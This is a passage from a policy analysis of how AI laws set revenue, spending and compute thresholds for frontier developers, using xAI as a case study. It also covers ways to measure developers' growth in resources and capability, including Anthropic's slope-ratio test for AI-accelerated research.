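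A longer measuring period can also delay classification. A threshold of $1.5 billion over 36 months has the same yearly average as $500 million over twelve, but a company with almost no history takes longer to reach it. The original start-up, still earning $75 million a month, would reach $1.5 billion only in August 2029, and a monthly check would classify it as large on 1 September. Averaging over past quarters similarly delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem because its thresholds are low for a three-year total, so a developer can reach them in a few months of heavy spending.

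### The same developer without sales

If the start-up had no revenue and everything else stayed the same, it would still become a frontier developer on 1 March 2028 and still spend its billionth dollar in June, but it would never become large under the state laws or the FRONTIER Act.

New York's original law could have covered a laboratory without customers because it tested spending on compute. According to Cooley, it also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions. They were the only change to a state's test this year, and they made the law less likely to cover such a laboratory.

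If such a laboratory launched its first product on 1 January 2029 and earned $75 million a month, the FRONTIER Act would classify it as large on 1 February and require a safety framework by 2 May. California would classify it as large on 1 January 2030. A laboratory that had spent years on a single very capable model could therefore sell that model for four months under the FRONTIER Act, or a year under California's law, before it had to publish a framework. This seems to me the worst case for tests that require revenue, since such a laboratory's first product may be the one that most needs a framework.

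### How the rules would have treated xAI

xAI grew about as fast as the invented start-up. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and in July 2024 it began training models at a new data centre in Memphis with about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In February 2025, less than two years after its founding, it released Grok 3, the first model known to exceed 10^26 operations. It merged the next month with X, the social network that Musk already controlled. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired the combined business in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials*.

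SpaceX published xAI's finances when it prepared to sell shares to the public, but the figures include the social network X. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) gives their combined revenue as $2.62 billion in 2024 and $3.2 billion in 2025, while their losses grew from $1.56 billion to $6.4 billion. Capital spending on AI was $12.7 billion in 2025. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports another $7.72 billion in the first three months of 2026.

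Suppose each rule had been in force throughout. The answers depend heavily on whether the rule counts affiliates.

| Rule | Counting affiliates | xAI alone |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold of 10^25 | By January 2025 | By January 2025 |
| California, large | When the Grok 3 run began | 2026 at the earliest, if it earned under $500 million in 2024 |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Probably when the Grok 3 run began | Once it had also earned over $50 million in 36 months |
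| FRONTIER Act, very large | Around the end of 2025 | Not by early 2026 |

California counts companies under common control as affiliates, so X's revenue would have counted towards xAI's even before the merger. X earned well over $500 million a year, so xAI would have become large on the day it began training Grok 3. Training probably began between July 2024, when the data centre opened, and January 2025. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 such chips need about a month to perform 10^26 operations, so the run must have started some weeks before the February release. California's law would therefore have covered xAI before it released Grok 3.

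The FRONTIER Act would probably have led to the same result. At $25,000 each, a conservative price for an H100, the chips in Memphis would have cost $2.5 billion, well over the bill's spending threshold. The result might have differed because the bill's definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting mistake, which might exclude two companies that one person controls directly.

The date xAI joins the very large tier depends on how much of its capital spending counts as development. If all of it counts and xAI spent the 2025 total evenly over the year, it would have passed $10 billion in October and joined the tier on 1 November 2025. If only 60% counts, because the other chips served customers, the date moves to 1 March 2026. Counting salaries, electricity and anything xAI spent before 2025 would make both dates earlier. The tier also requires revenue above $5 billion over 36 months,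 which xAI could reach only with the help of X or SpaceX.

California's test would have classified xAI as a large developer much later if it had not counted affiliates' revenue. The published figures don't show what xAI earned by itself, but in 2024 it sold its chatbot mostly through X subscriptions. If its own revenue was below $500 million that year, it could not have been classified as large before 1 January 2026, more than ten months after Grok 3's release. If its revenue fell short again in 2025, the earliest date would be 1 January 2027.

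A revenue-based rule would have covered xAI promptly because its founder also owned a social network, while an independent laboratory with the same chips, staff and models would have been covered a year or two later. Ownership now matters even more to xAI's status. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) puts first-quarter 2026 revenue for the unit containing X and xAI at $818 million, but SpaceX as a whole had revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025. Revenue from rockets and satellite internet would keep xAI in the large class even if nobody paid for Grok.

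None of the state laws had passed when xAI released Grok 3. The EU's AI Act was already in force, but its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, after xAI had also released Grok 4. For xAI, most of the lag came from the time it took to pass these laws and bring their duties into effect.

### Who can change the thresholds

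After a law passes, someone may still have to adjust its thresholds as the technology changes. The three main arrangements for doing this differ in who decides and in whether they can raise or lower the threshold.

| Law | Who decides | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | When necessary, then three to six months for objections |
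| California | The legislature, after yearly advice | Up or down | Usually the January after a new law passes |
| FRONTIER Act | An official in the Commerce Department | Up only | Review at least every two years, then at least 180 days |

The EU has the strongest power to update its thresholds. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the Commission to amend them when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that does not need the full legislative process.

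The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief governments in September 2025 on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change by April 2026. The EU amended the AI Act for the first time in July 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable, and the amended text still contains the 10^25 threshold.

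A higher compute threshold would help Mistral more than it would help the Commission find the next DeepSeek. The Commission's power to designate a capable model below the threshold is more useful for that. Yet an internal document from early 2026 listed the criteria for designation among the tasks that the Commission had made less of a priority, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cautions that this may not mean the Commission has postponed the criteria beyond 2026. That summary's headline lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities.

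Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 included a faster procedure that let the Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation, but the legislature removed this power in response to opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology now recommends changes to the legislature, which has to pass them itself, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The first report is due on 1 January 2027. The department stopped accepting public comments for the review at the start of June 2026, and in August the register in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* showed no report filed.

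Even if the legislature accepts a recommendation at once, the change will take time. A bill based on the January 2027 report could pass that autumn and take effect on 1 January 2028. Evidence that appears in February 2027 would be too late for that report. It could be included in the next one, but would probably not affect the law until January 2029. An urgent bill can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds majority.

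New York gave its new office broad power to make rules, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that a regulation generally can't override a definition in a statute, only clarify it. The office could perhaps explain how to count revenue, but changing the $500 million figure would probably require the legislature.

### Why raising a threshold isn't enough

The FRONTIER Act requires the official to set each threshold at the level that best covers developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the others. But in the regular review, the official considers only whether an increase is warranted. If the evidence supported a lower threshold, the official could only leave the present one in place.

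Raising a threshold can remove developers from the class but cannot add any. This works well against over-coverage, since a higher compute threshold would drop developers that passed the old one only because chips had become cheaper. It would still not cover the developer of a capable model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

Raising a threshold also delays the classification of companies that are still growing. Suppose the official had raised the spending threshold from $1 billion to $2 billion before the invented start-up reached it, and the start-up went on to spend $150 million a month after June 2028. It would be classified as large on 1 February 2029 instead of 1 July 2028. The higher threshold would permanently exempt some slower-growing companies, but it would only delay this one's classification by seven months.

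A fixed compute threshold can cover more unremarkable models as computing gets cheaper and also miss more remarkable ones as better algorithms reduce the compute they need, so no single number corrects both errors. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, tried a different remedy for each. Under its May 2024 draft, a model could qualify by meeting either the compute threshold or the standard of expected performance. The Institute for Law & AI describes the second option as protection against missing capable models that used little compute. The final version dropped that standard and required a training cost above $100 million as well as enough compute, which would have excluded models that were cheap to train.

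Congress has reasons to let an agency raise thresholds but not lower them. Companies can plan without worrying that an official will suddenly extend the law to them, and Congress keeps control over how many businesses it regulates. An agency that widened its own reach might also face lawsuits, and US courts have become less willing to defer to agencies' readings of the law. Congress could address much of this concern by letting the agency lower thresholds, but only to a minimum set in the statute.

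Under a calendar-year test, even the power to lower the threshold would do little to classify the invented start-up sooner. If California halved its threshold to $250 million, the start-up would still not count as a large developer until 1 January 2029, because it earned only $20 million in 2027. To cover it a year earlier, California would have to lower the threshold below $20 million, which would also cover many small companies. Under a monthly test of revenue over the preceding twelve months, halving the threshold would move the date from 1 August to 1 May 2028.

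## Measuring how fast a developer's resources grow

A regulator that measured growth could notice the invented start-up before it reached any threshold. For inputs such as compute and money, the basic measure is the yearly growth factor, the latest reading divided by the reading a year earlier. If the readings are more than a year apart, the yearly factor is a geometric average. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. That is 17-fold growth in two years, or a yearly growth factor of about 4 (the square root of 17).

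### Who knows the figures

A regulator could measure the growth of at least six inputs. The developer knows all of them well before outsiders do.

| Input | Who holds the data | When outsiders learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | The developer | After release, if it publishes enough for an estimate |
| Total compute | The developer and the cloud companies it rents from | About nine months after the date measured, in Epoch AI's latest estimates |
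| Development spending | The developer | Some weeks after each quarter if its shares trade publicly, otherwise through leaks |
| Revenue | The developer | The same, though private companies often announce good figures |
| Funding | The developer and its investors | Usually when the company or the press announces a deal |
| Research staff | The developer | Only roughly, from job postings and online profiles |

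These delays affect research as well as regulation. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of the data behind their forecast because Epoch AI's database lags new releases by a few months. Epoch AI can break down spending at only three developers: Anthropic, for which it relied on press reports, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which published accounts when they prepared to go public. Outsiders therefore know most about companies that are already big enough to do so. A regulator that wanted to follow newcomers would have to ask them for the figures.

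Anyone measuring a developer's growth would have to choose which input to ask about, because inputs can grow at very different rates. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, compares the company's first half of 2026 with its first half of 2025.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
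|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Training, research and internal use (estimated minimum) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |

A rule for developers that grow tenfold in a year would cover Anthropic if the rule measured revenue, but not if it used any of the other three measures. The row for training and research is the best guide to what the company might build next, but it is the only row that had to be estimated, because Anthropic runs its chips as a shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them.

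The largest training run can also understate growth. OpenAI's largest known run is still the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. By this measure the company stopped growing, even though its total compute more than quadrupled in 2025.

The measured growth rate also depends on the period chosen. When Epoch AI compared the two companies' revenue, Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year since first reaching $1 billion, but only sevenfold a year since July 2025, and Epoch AI thought growth might be slowing. Epoch AI later reported that Anthropic more than tripled its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, in the first quarter of 2026. Tripling every quarter would be 81-fold growth in a year. Measuring over a short period shows a change of pace sooner, but extrapolating from one good quarter can produce an absurdly high forecast.

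Growth rates also magnify errors in the estimates used to calculate them. For example, Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Suppose a developer's compute really grew fourfold. If the first estimate were too low by that factor and the second too high, growth would appear to be 19-fold. If the errors went the other way, the developer's compute would appear to have fallen.

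### Time to a threshold

A growth factor becomes more useful when combined with the developer's present size. If a developer's largest run used C operations and grows by a factor of g each year, after t years it will be C × g^t. Setting this equal to a threshold T and solving for t gives:

t = ln(T/C) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the formula's results for developers that have just completed a run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and are heading for the state threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

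| Yearly growth | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Largest run after one year | Largest run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 30-fold | 0.7 years | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^27 |

A size test would classify these developers the same way today. If their growth continued, the fastest would pass 10^26 a year before the slowest did, and would be training far larger models by the time the slowest caught up to that threshold.

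If the threshold is also growing, one divides g by the threshold's growth factor. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year. If a threshold rose at that rate, the developer growing fourfold would fall further behind each year and never reach it, because 4/5 is less than 1.

The weakest assumption is that g stays constant. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, when they reach about nine months and extending them further is no longer worthwhile. Run length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. If nothing replaces that contribution, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) allowed for a slowdown in the growth of training costs by lengthening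 their projected doubling time by 1.5 months each year, though he chose that figure arbitrarily.

The leaders may also run into a shortage of chips. They have been expanding faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, which they can do only while other users hold a large share of it. Epoch AI expects the leaders' growth to depend more directly on chip production once their share is much larger. A newcomer with a tiny share of the world's chips could keep growing quickly for longer, if it could pay for more chips.

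The formula is least reliable for very small developers. Suppose a university group trains a model with 10^21 FLOP one year and 10^23 the next. At that hundredfold annual growth, the formula estimates that the group will reach 10^26 in 1.5 years, sooner than the established developer growing fourfold. But at the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, the group's last run cost about $70,000, and a run at the threshold would cost $70 million. A regulator would want to know whether the group had any prospect of getting the money or the chips.

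### Contracts as early signs

A company's commitments can help show how fast its resources will grow, which past growth can't. Before a developer can train a much larger model, someone has to raise the money, order chips or sign a cloud contract, secure electricity, and often put up a building. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its contracts show growth that hasn't yet appeared in its spending. Its minimum purchase commitments rose nearly fivefold in six months, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion, while its compute spending in that half-year was only 1.8 times that of the half-year before.

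An investment announcement also gave early notice of Anthropic's growth. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, the company said it would invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI later identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. By the end of July, its annualised revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion. Anthropic was already far above every revenue threshold, so the early notice would not have changed its legal class, but similar notice could change a smaller company's.

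Contract totals are easy to misread as annual spending. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. That figure is the value of the deals, not the amount spent in those months. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), a Reuters report, says the company plans to spend $518 billion in the coming year, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* describes the Reuters figure as covering a decade. The decade must be right, since Anthropic's total operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion.

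Spread evenly over ten years, $518 billion is about $52 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. The ten-year average is therefore only about 30% above what the company already spends. Actual payments will be uneven, and Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered. A regulator would need the delivery schedule to calculate growth.

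It would also need the contracts' exit terms. About 80% of the $518 billion is non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, according to IBTimes UK. Later tallies reach $807 billion, but some of those agreements are conditional, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. One of the largest, worth up to $120.5 billion, is with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX unit that includes xAI. After the first months of 2027, either side can end it with 90 days' notice. It would be reasonable to count a deal like that only for the period in which neither side can end it.

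### Watching data centres being built

Contracts are usually secret until a company goes public, but a large data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, then estimates their power from the cooling equipment outside. At a Google site in Omaha, for example, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. Epoch AI then converts power to computing capacity using what it knows about the chips each owner has been buying. About 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

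The table lists the three largest sites by computing capacity in Epoch AI's data. "IT power" excludes cooling and other overheads. Capacity is in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance.

| Site | Owner | Known users | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 MW | 1.11 million |
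| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million |

Even these figures are uncertain. *Trends in AI*, which Epoch AI updated in November, puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million.

Construction gives earlier notice of growth than almost any other sign. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took between one and 3.6 years from the start of building to reach a gigawatt of total power. Construction also helps check the time-to-threshold formula. After two years, the developer growing 30-fold would need 9 × 10^27 operations for its largest run, which would take the whole of Colossus 2 about eight months at 40% of full speed. If the developer had no claim on a site of that size, built or under construction, the forecast would almost certainly be wrong.

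Satellite imagery is much better for tracking the largest developers than for finding a newcomer like DeepSeek. The 96 sites Epoch AI tracks hold about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch AI is more likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts. At Colossus 2's efficiency, about 85 megawatts would power 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month. A newcomer could therefore train a frontier model in an untracked data centre, or in rented space at a tracked one.

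### Delays, shared sites and customers

Many announced data centre projects arrive late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports the data firm Sightline Climate's estimate that up to half of the projects due in 2026 could be delayed, and that as much as 11 gigawatts shows no sign of construction. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data on the industry, disputes this. Over six months, its forecast of the capacity that the largest cloud companies would have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and its forecast for sites they rent by less than 5%. Sightline's figure includes projects that exist only as announcements, which may explain some of the disagreement. A rule would be safer if it counted a data centre only after construction had started, as Epoch AI does.

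Projects under construction are also delayed, though often by less. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* moved the expected opening of the last two buildings at Stargate Abilene from July to November. A four-month error matters little in a two-year forecast. Cancellation is more serious because a regulator would have classified a developer based on chips it never got.

When companies share a site, it is unclear whose growth the site represents. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting capacity there and at an older site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Counting the entire site towards its owner would overstate SpaceXAI's resources and understate Anthropic's. If both companies reported it in full, a regulator would count the same chips twice. Epoch AI says the arrangement at any given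 site is often secret, so only the companies can disclose how the capacity is divided.

Much of a developer's compute also goes to serving customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for this and half for research, including training. A developer with a popular chatbot could therefore add compute very quickly while its models barely improved. Counting only training and research compute would avoid this problem, but Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that both uses draw on the same chips. A developer could move chips from serving customers to training if it were willing to give up some revenue. Research compute is therefore the better measure of how much research a developer is doing now, while total compute better shows how much it could do.

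### Laws that already look ahead

The EU's duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 and the US definitions that cover a company from the start of training already use one kind of commitment, the decision to train. According to a recital in the AI Act, large training runs take planning and developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. Both rules rely on the developer's own plan, which is far more accurate than an outsider's extrapolation.

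If runs longer than about nine months are rarely worthwhile, a rule that applies from the start of training will seldom give more than nine months' notice before the run ends. Asking about chip orders or construction could add a year or more of notice, but the plans might fall through.

The EU notifications would also give officials little data for calculating growth. If a developer notified the Commission of a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and another of 10^26 a year later, officials could calculate fivefold growth, but the developer would already have been in the class for a year. The Commission would have no data on a newcomer whose runs had grown from 10^23 to 10^24, because the duty to notify begins at 10^25.

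## Measuring how fast a developer's capabilities grow

A regulator cares about a developer's chips and contracts mainly because they may lead to better models. It can also measure that improvement directly, using the developer's scores on a capability index and the release dates of its models. The capability slope is how many index points the developer's best score rises per year. Subtracting the leader's slope from the developer's gives the rate at which the gap between them is closing. Dividing the developer's slope by its own earlier slope shows whether its progress is speeding up.

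### Slope, gap and catch-up time

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, but by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. A developer might therefore have more than doubled its rate of progress on the index just by adopting a method its rivals already used.

A single developer's best score also rises in steps. Muse Spark, for example, raised Meta's best score by more than 21 points in one release, and a slope measured shortly before that release would not have predicted the increase.

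Catch-up time is how long a follower would need to reach the leader if both kept their present pace:

catch-up time = (leader's score − follower's score) / (follower's slope − leader's slope)

Suppose a follower is at 130 points and gains 20 a year, while the leader is at 145 and gains 14. If the leader has kept up its present pace, it passed 130 about 13 months ago (15/14 of a year), so the follower is 13 months behind. The 15-point gap shrinks by 6 points a year, so the catch-up time is 2.5 years. The catch-up time is very sensitive to errors in the slopes, as the table shows for an error of 5 points a year in either direction.

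| Difference in slopes | Catch-up time | Time until the follower is 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 11 points a year | 1.4 years | About 1 month |
| 6 points a year | 2.5 years | 2 months |
| 1 point a year | 15 years | 1 year |

A slightly larger error would make the difference negative, and the follower would never catch up. The last column matters more for a law that covers every developer within a year of the best. The leader gains 14 points in 12 months, so the follower has to narrow the gap by only one point to be covered. Even in the slowest case, that takes only a year, so a regulator could act on this forecast long before it could tell whether the follower would ever lead.

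An error of 5 points a year isn't unusual. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for xAI's Grok 4 was about 10 points wide, and two scores that uncertain, a year apart, could easily produce such an error. The same uncertainty causes larger errors over shorter periods. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored a little over 147.5 in January 2026, and its Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, a gain of about 4 points in three months. That is roughly 16 points a year, slightly faster than the leaders. But an error of one point in either score would change Moonshot's slope by 4 points a year, enough to show it falling behind the leaders instead of catching up. Over two years the same error would change the slope by only half a point a year, but a newcomer rarely has two years of scores, and a developer with only one scored model has no slope.

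The formula also assumes that the follower's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. In practice followers learn from leaders, for example by reading their papers or distilling their models, and they have less to learn as they get closer. Gan models this by splitting a follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the follower's own research is slower than the leader's progress, the gap shrinks towards a fixed size instead of closing:

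final gap = (leader's slope − slope from the follower's own research) / share of the gap closed by diffusion each year

Suppose 12 of the follower's 20 points a year come from its own research and 8 from diffusion. Diffusion then closes 8/15 of the gap per year, and the final gap is (14 − 12) / (8/15), or 3.75 points. Under the simple formula, the follower catches up after 2.5 years, but in Gan's model it would still be almost 7 points behind at that time. In Gan's illustrative scenario, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. With that share, the gap in this example would stop shrinking at about 9 points.

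Nobody has measured this share for a real company, and Gan gets the 81% by fitting the model to assumed figures for the follower's lag and catch-up time. Even so, simple catch-up times are clearly too short for followers that depend on the leader. Such a follower could still matter a great deal, since a gap of 9 points is only about eight months of the leader's progress.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

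In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company introduced a test for a change in its own slope. Anthropic had released the model in April only to selected partners, because of its skill at hacking. It wanted to know whether AI was starting to speed up its research. Its safety policy sets a threshold at AI compressing two years of progress into one. The test has five steps:

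1. Score each Claude model on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch AI index, and keep only the highest score from the model's various settings.
2. Drop every model that didn't beat all the earlier ones.
3. Choose an earlier model as the breakpoint, then fit one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier slope.
5. Repeat this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest one.

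Anthropic divided the slope after the breakpoint by the slope before it and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the pace hadn't changed. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6.

The higher figure covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic later put the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. An error of 3 points over two months changes a slope by 18 points a year, which is more than the entire earlier slope. The ratio of 1.86 is therefore safer to quote, though it also depends on very few models.

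Anthropic checked how fragile the result was by removing groups of tests and models. It also repeated the analysis using only the data available at each past release, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend at first. Its biggest worry was the choice of tests, because few were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and a different reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

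The ratio's one advantage for a regulator is that it doesn't depend on the index's units. Doubling every score would double both slopes and leave the ratio unchanged. But using the ratio assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, and nobody can show that this is true.

A ratio near 2 can also have causes other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI looked for a breakpoint in the best score from any developer and found one in April 2024, after which the score rose 90% faster. Growth in METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete also sped up that year, by 40%. Epoch AI connects both changes with the rise of reasoning models. In a fuller analysis of four measures, Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. New training methods developed by people can apparently produce a ratio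 close to the lower end of Anthropic's range.

### What caused the Mythos jump

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped much. This is its most direct evidence and also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic shared the details only with some external reviewers. It added that any help from AI reflected in the ratio would have come from the models before Mythos Preview, and that the new model's own effect on research would show up only in its successors.

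Another explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale. On that scale, Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead, so the field as a whole hadn't sped up. The public scores fit this account. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page lists Anthropic's best model of February 2026 at 156 points and OpenAI's March model at 160.

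The conversion itself is shaky. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, questioned whether it meant anything. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports hearing that the converted score was slightly too high because Anthropic had set its scale by the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. thezvi accepts the comparison with OpenAI but thinks forecasts of Claude should compare it with earlier Claude models. If Claude usually does worse on the index than its other abilities suggest, and then stops doing so, Anthropic's trend has changed, whatever other companies are doing.

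Naam and thezvi are answering different questions. Naam's comparison is evidence against the whole field having accelerated, which matters to someone worried about AI research speeding itself up. A regulator classifying companies wants to know whether Anthropic moved up relative to its rivals, and it did. For that purpose, progress from catching up matters as much as progress from any other cause.

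Model size may explain much of the jump. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A developer can make a jump like that by spending more on one model, but can't keep making such jumps at the same rate.

Opus 4.7, released nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, supported the idea of a single jump because it returned to the earlier trend. Anthropic had fitted a slope of 13.6 points a year to its models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post on the blog thezvi, took this as more evidence that size explained the jump. Opus 4.7's result is much weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, since nine days was hardly enough time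 for it to help.

Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, is a better test of whether Mythos Preview's jump was the start of a compounding acceleration. If it was, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview was. But Anthropic scored it at 161.3, 2.4 points above Mythos Preview after about two months. That is roughly 14 points a year, the same as the old pace. In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model to score above the line, and Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive". After Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend upwards once without making it steeper.

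A rule based on the slope ratio would therefore have been hard to apply in April. Whether Anthropic exceeded a limit of 2 would have depended on the choice of breakpoint, and the company's pace returned to normal within months. Its capability level stayed higher, though, so a regulator would have been wrong to treat the jump as a false alarm.

The whole field may have sped up a little since then. By December 2026 the best score on the public index was 173, which is 13 points above OpenAI's March model and implies a slope of at least 17 points a year. Few tests can measure models this strong, so the difference from the earlier slope of 14 points a year could be an error.

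### How fast a company does research

A company's research can speed up months before a better model appears. Measures of research speed could therefore give a regulator earlier notice than an index can, and some developers already use them in their safety policies.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The higher one, "Critical", covers fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be the company making a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. This tests the company, because a model has no pace of progress. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, which would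 come much sooner than a fivefold speed-up. Requiring the pace to last for months is sensible, since Anthropic's ratio briefly reached 4.3 and then fell back.

The speed-up is hard to measure. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. METR suspected that the answers were too high, and Todd cites its earlier finding that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced the model, puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6-fold, up from 1.4-fold at the start of the year. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) recommended a larger sample, finer answer options and other kinds of evidence. It also found that Anthropic had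 counted a missing answer as a no.

Even an accurate survey wouldn't show how fast the company's models were improving, because researchers also need compute for their experiments. A simple model of this is:

speed-up in progress = (speed-up of researchers)^b

Here b is between 0 and 1, and is smaller if compute is the main bottleneck. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take a roughly 40-fold speed-up of researchers, ten times the fourfold speed-up it observed. Fitting the formula to this gives b = 0.19. Todd thinks that a 1.6-fold speed-up of researchers would raise overall progress by a factor of 1.2, which gives b = 0.39.

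| Speed-up of researchers | Overall progress if b = 0.19 | Overall progress if b = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 4-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 6-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 40-fold | 2.0-fold | 4.2-fold |

If researchers worked six times as fast, Anthropic would cross its threshold at the higher value of b but remain far below it at the lower value. Nobody knows b well, so a regulator with only a survey result couldn't tell whether a developer had passed the threshold.

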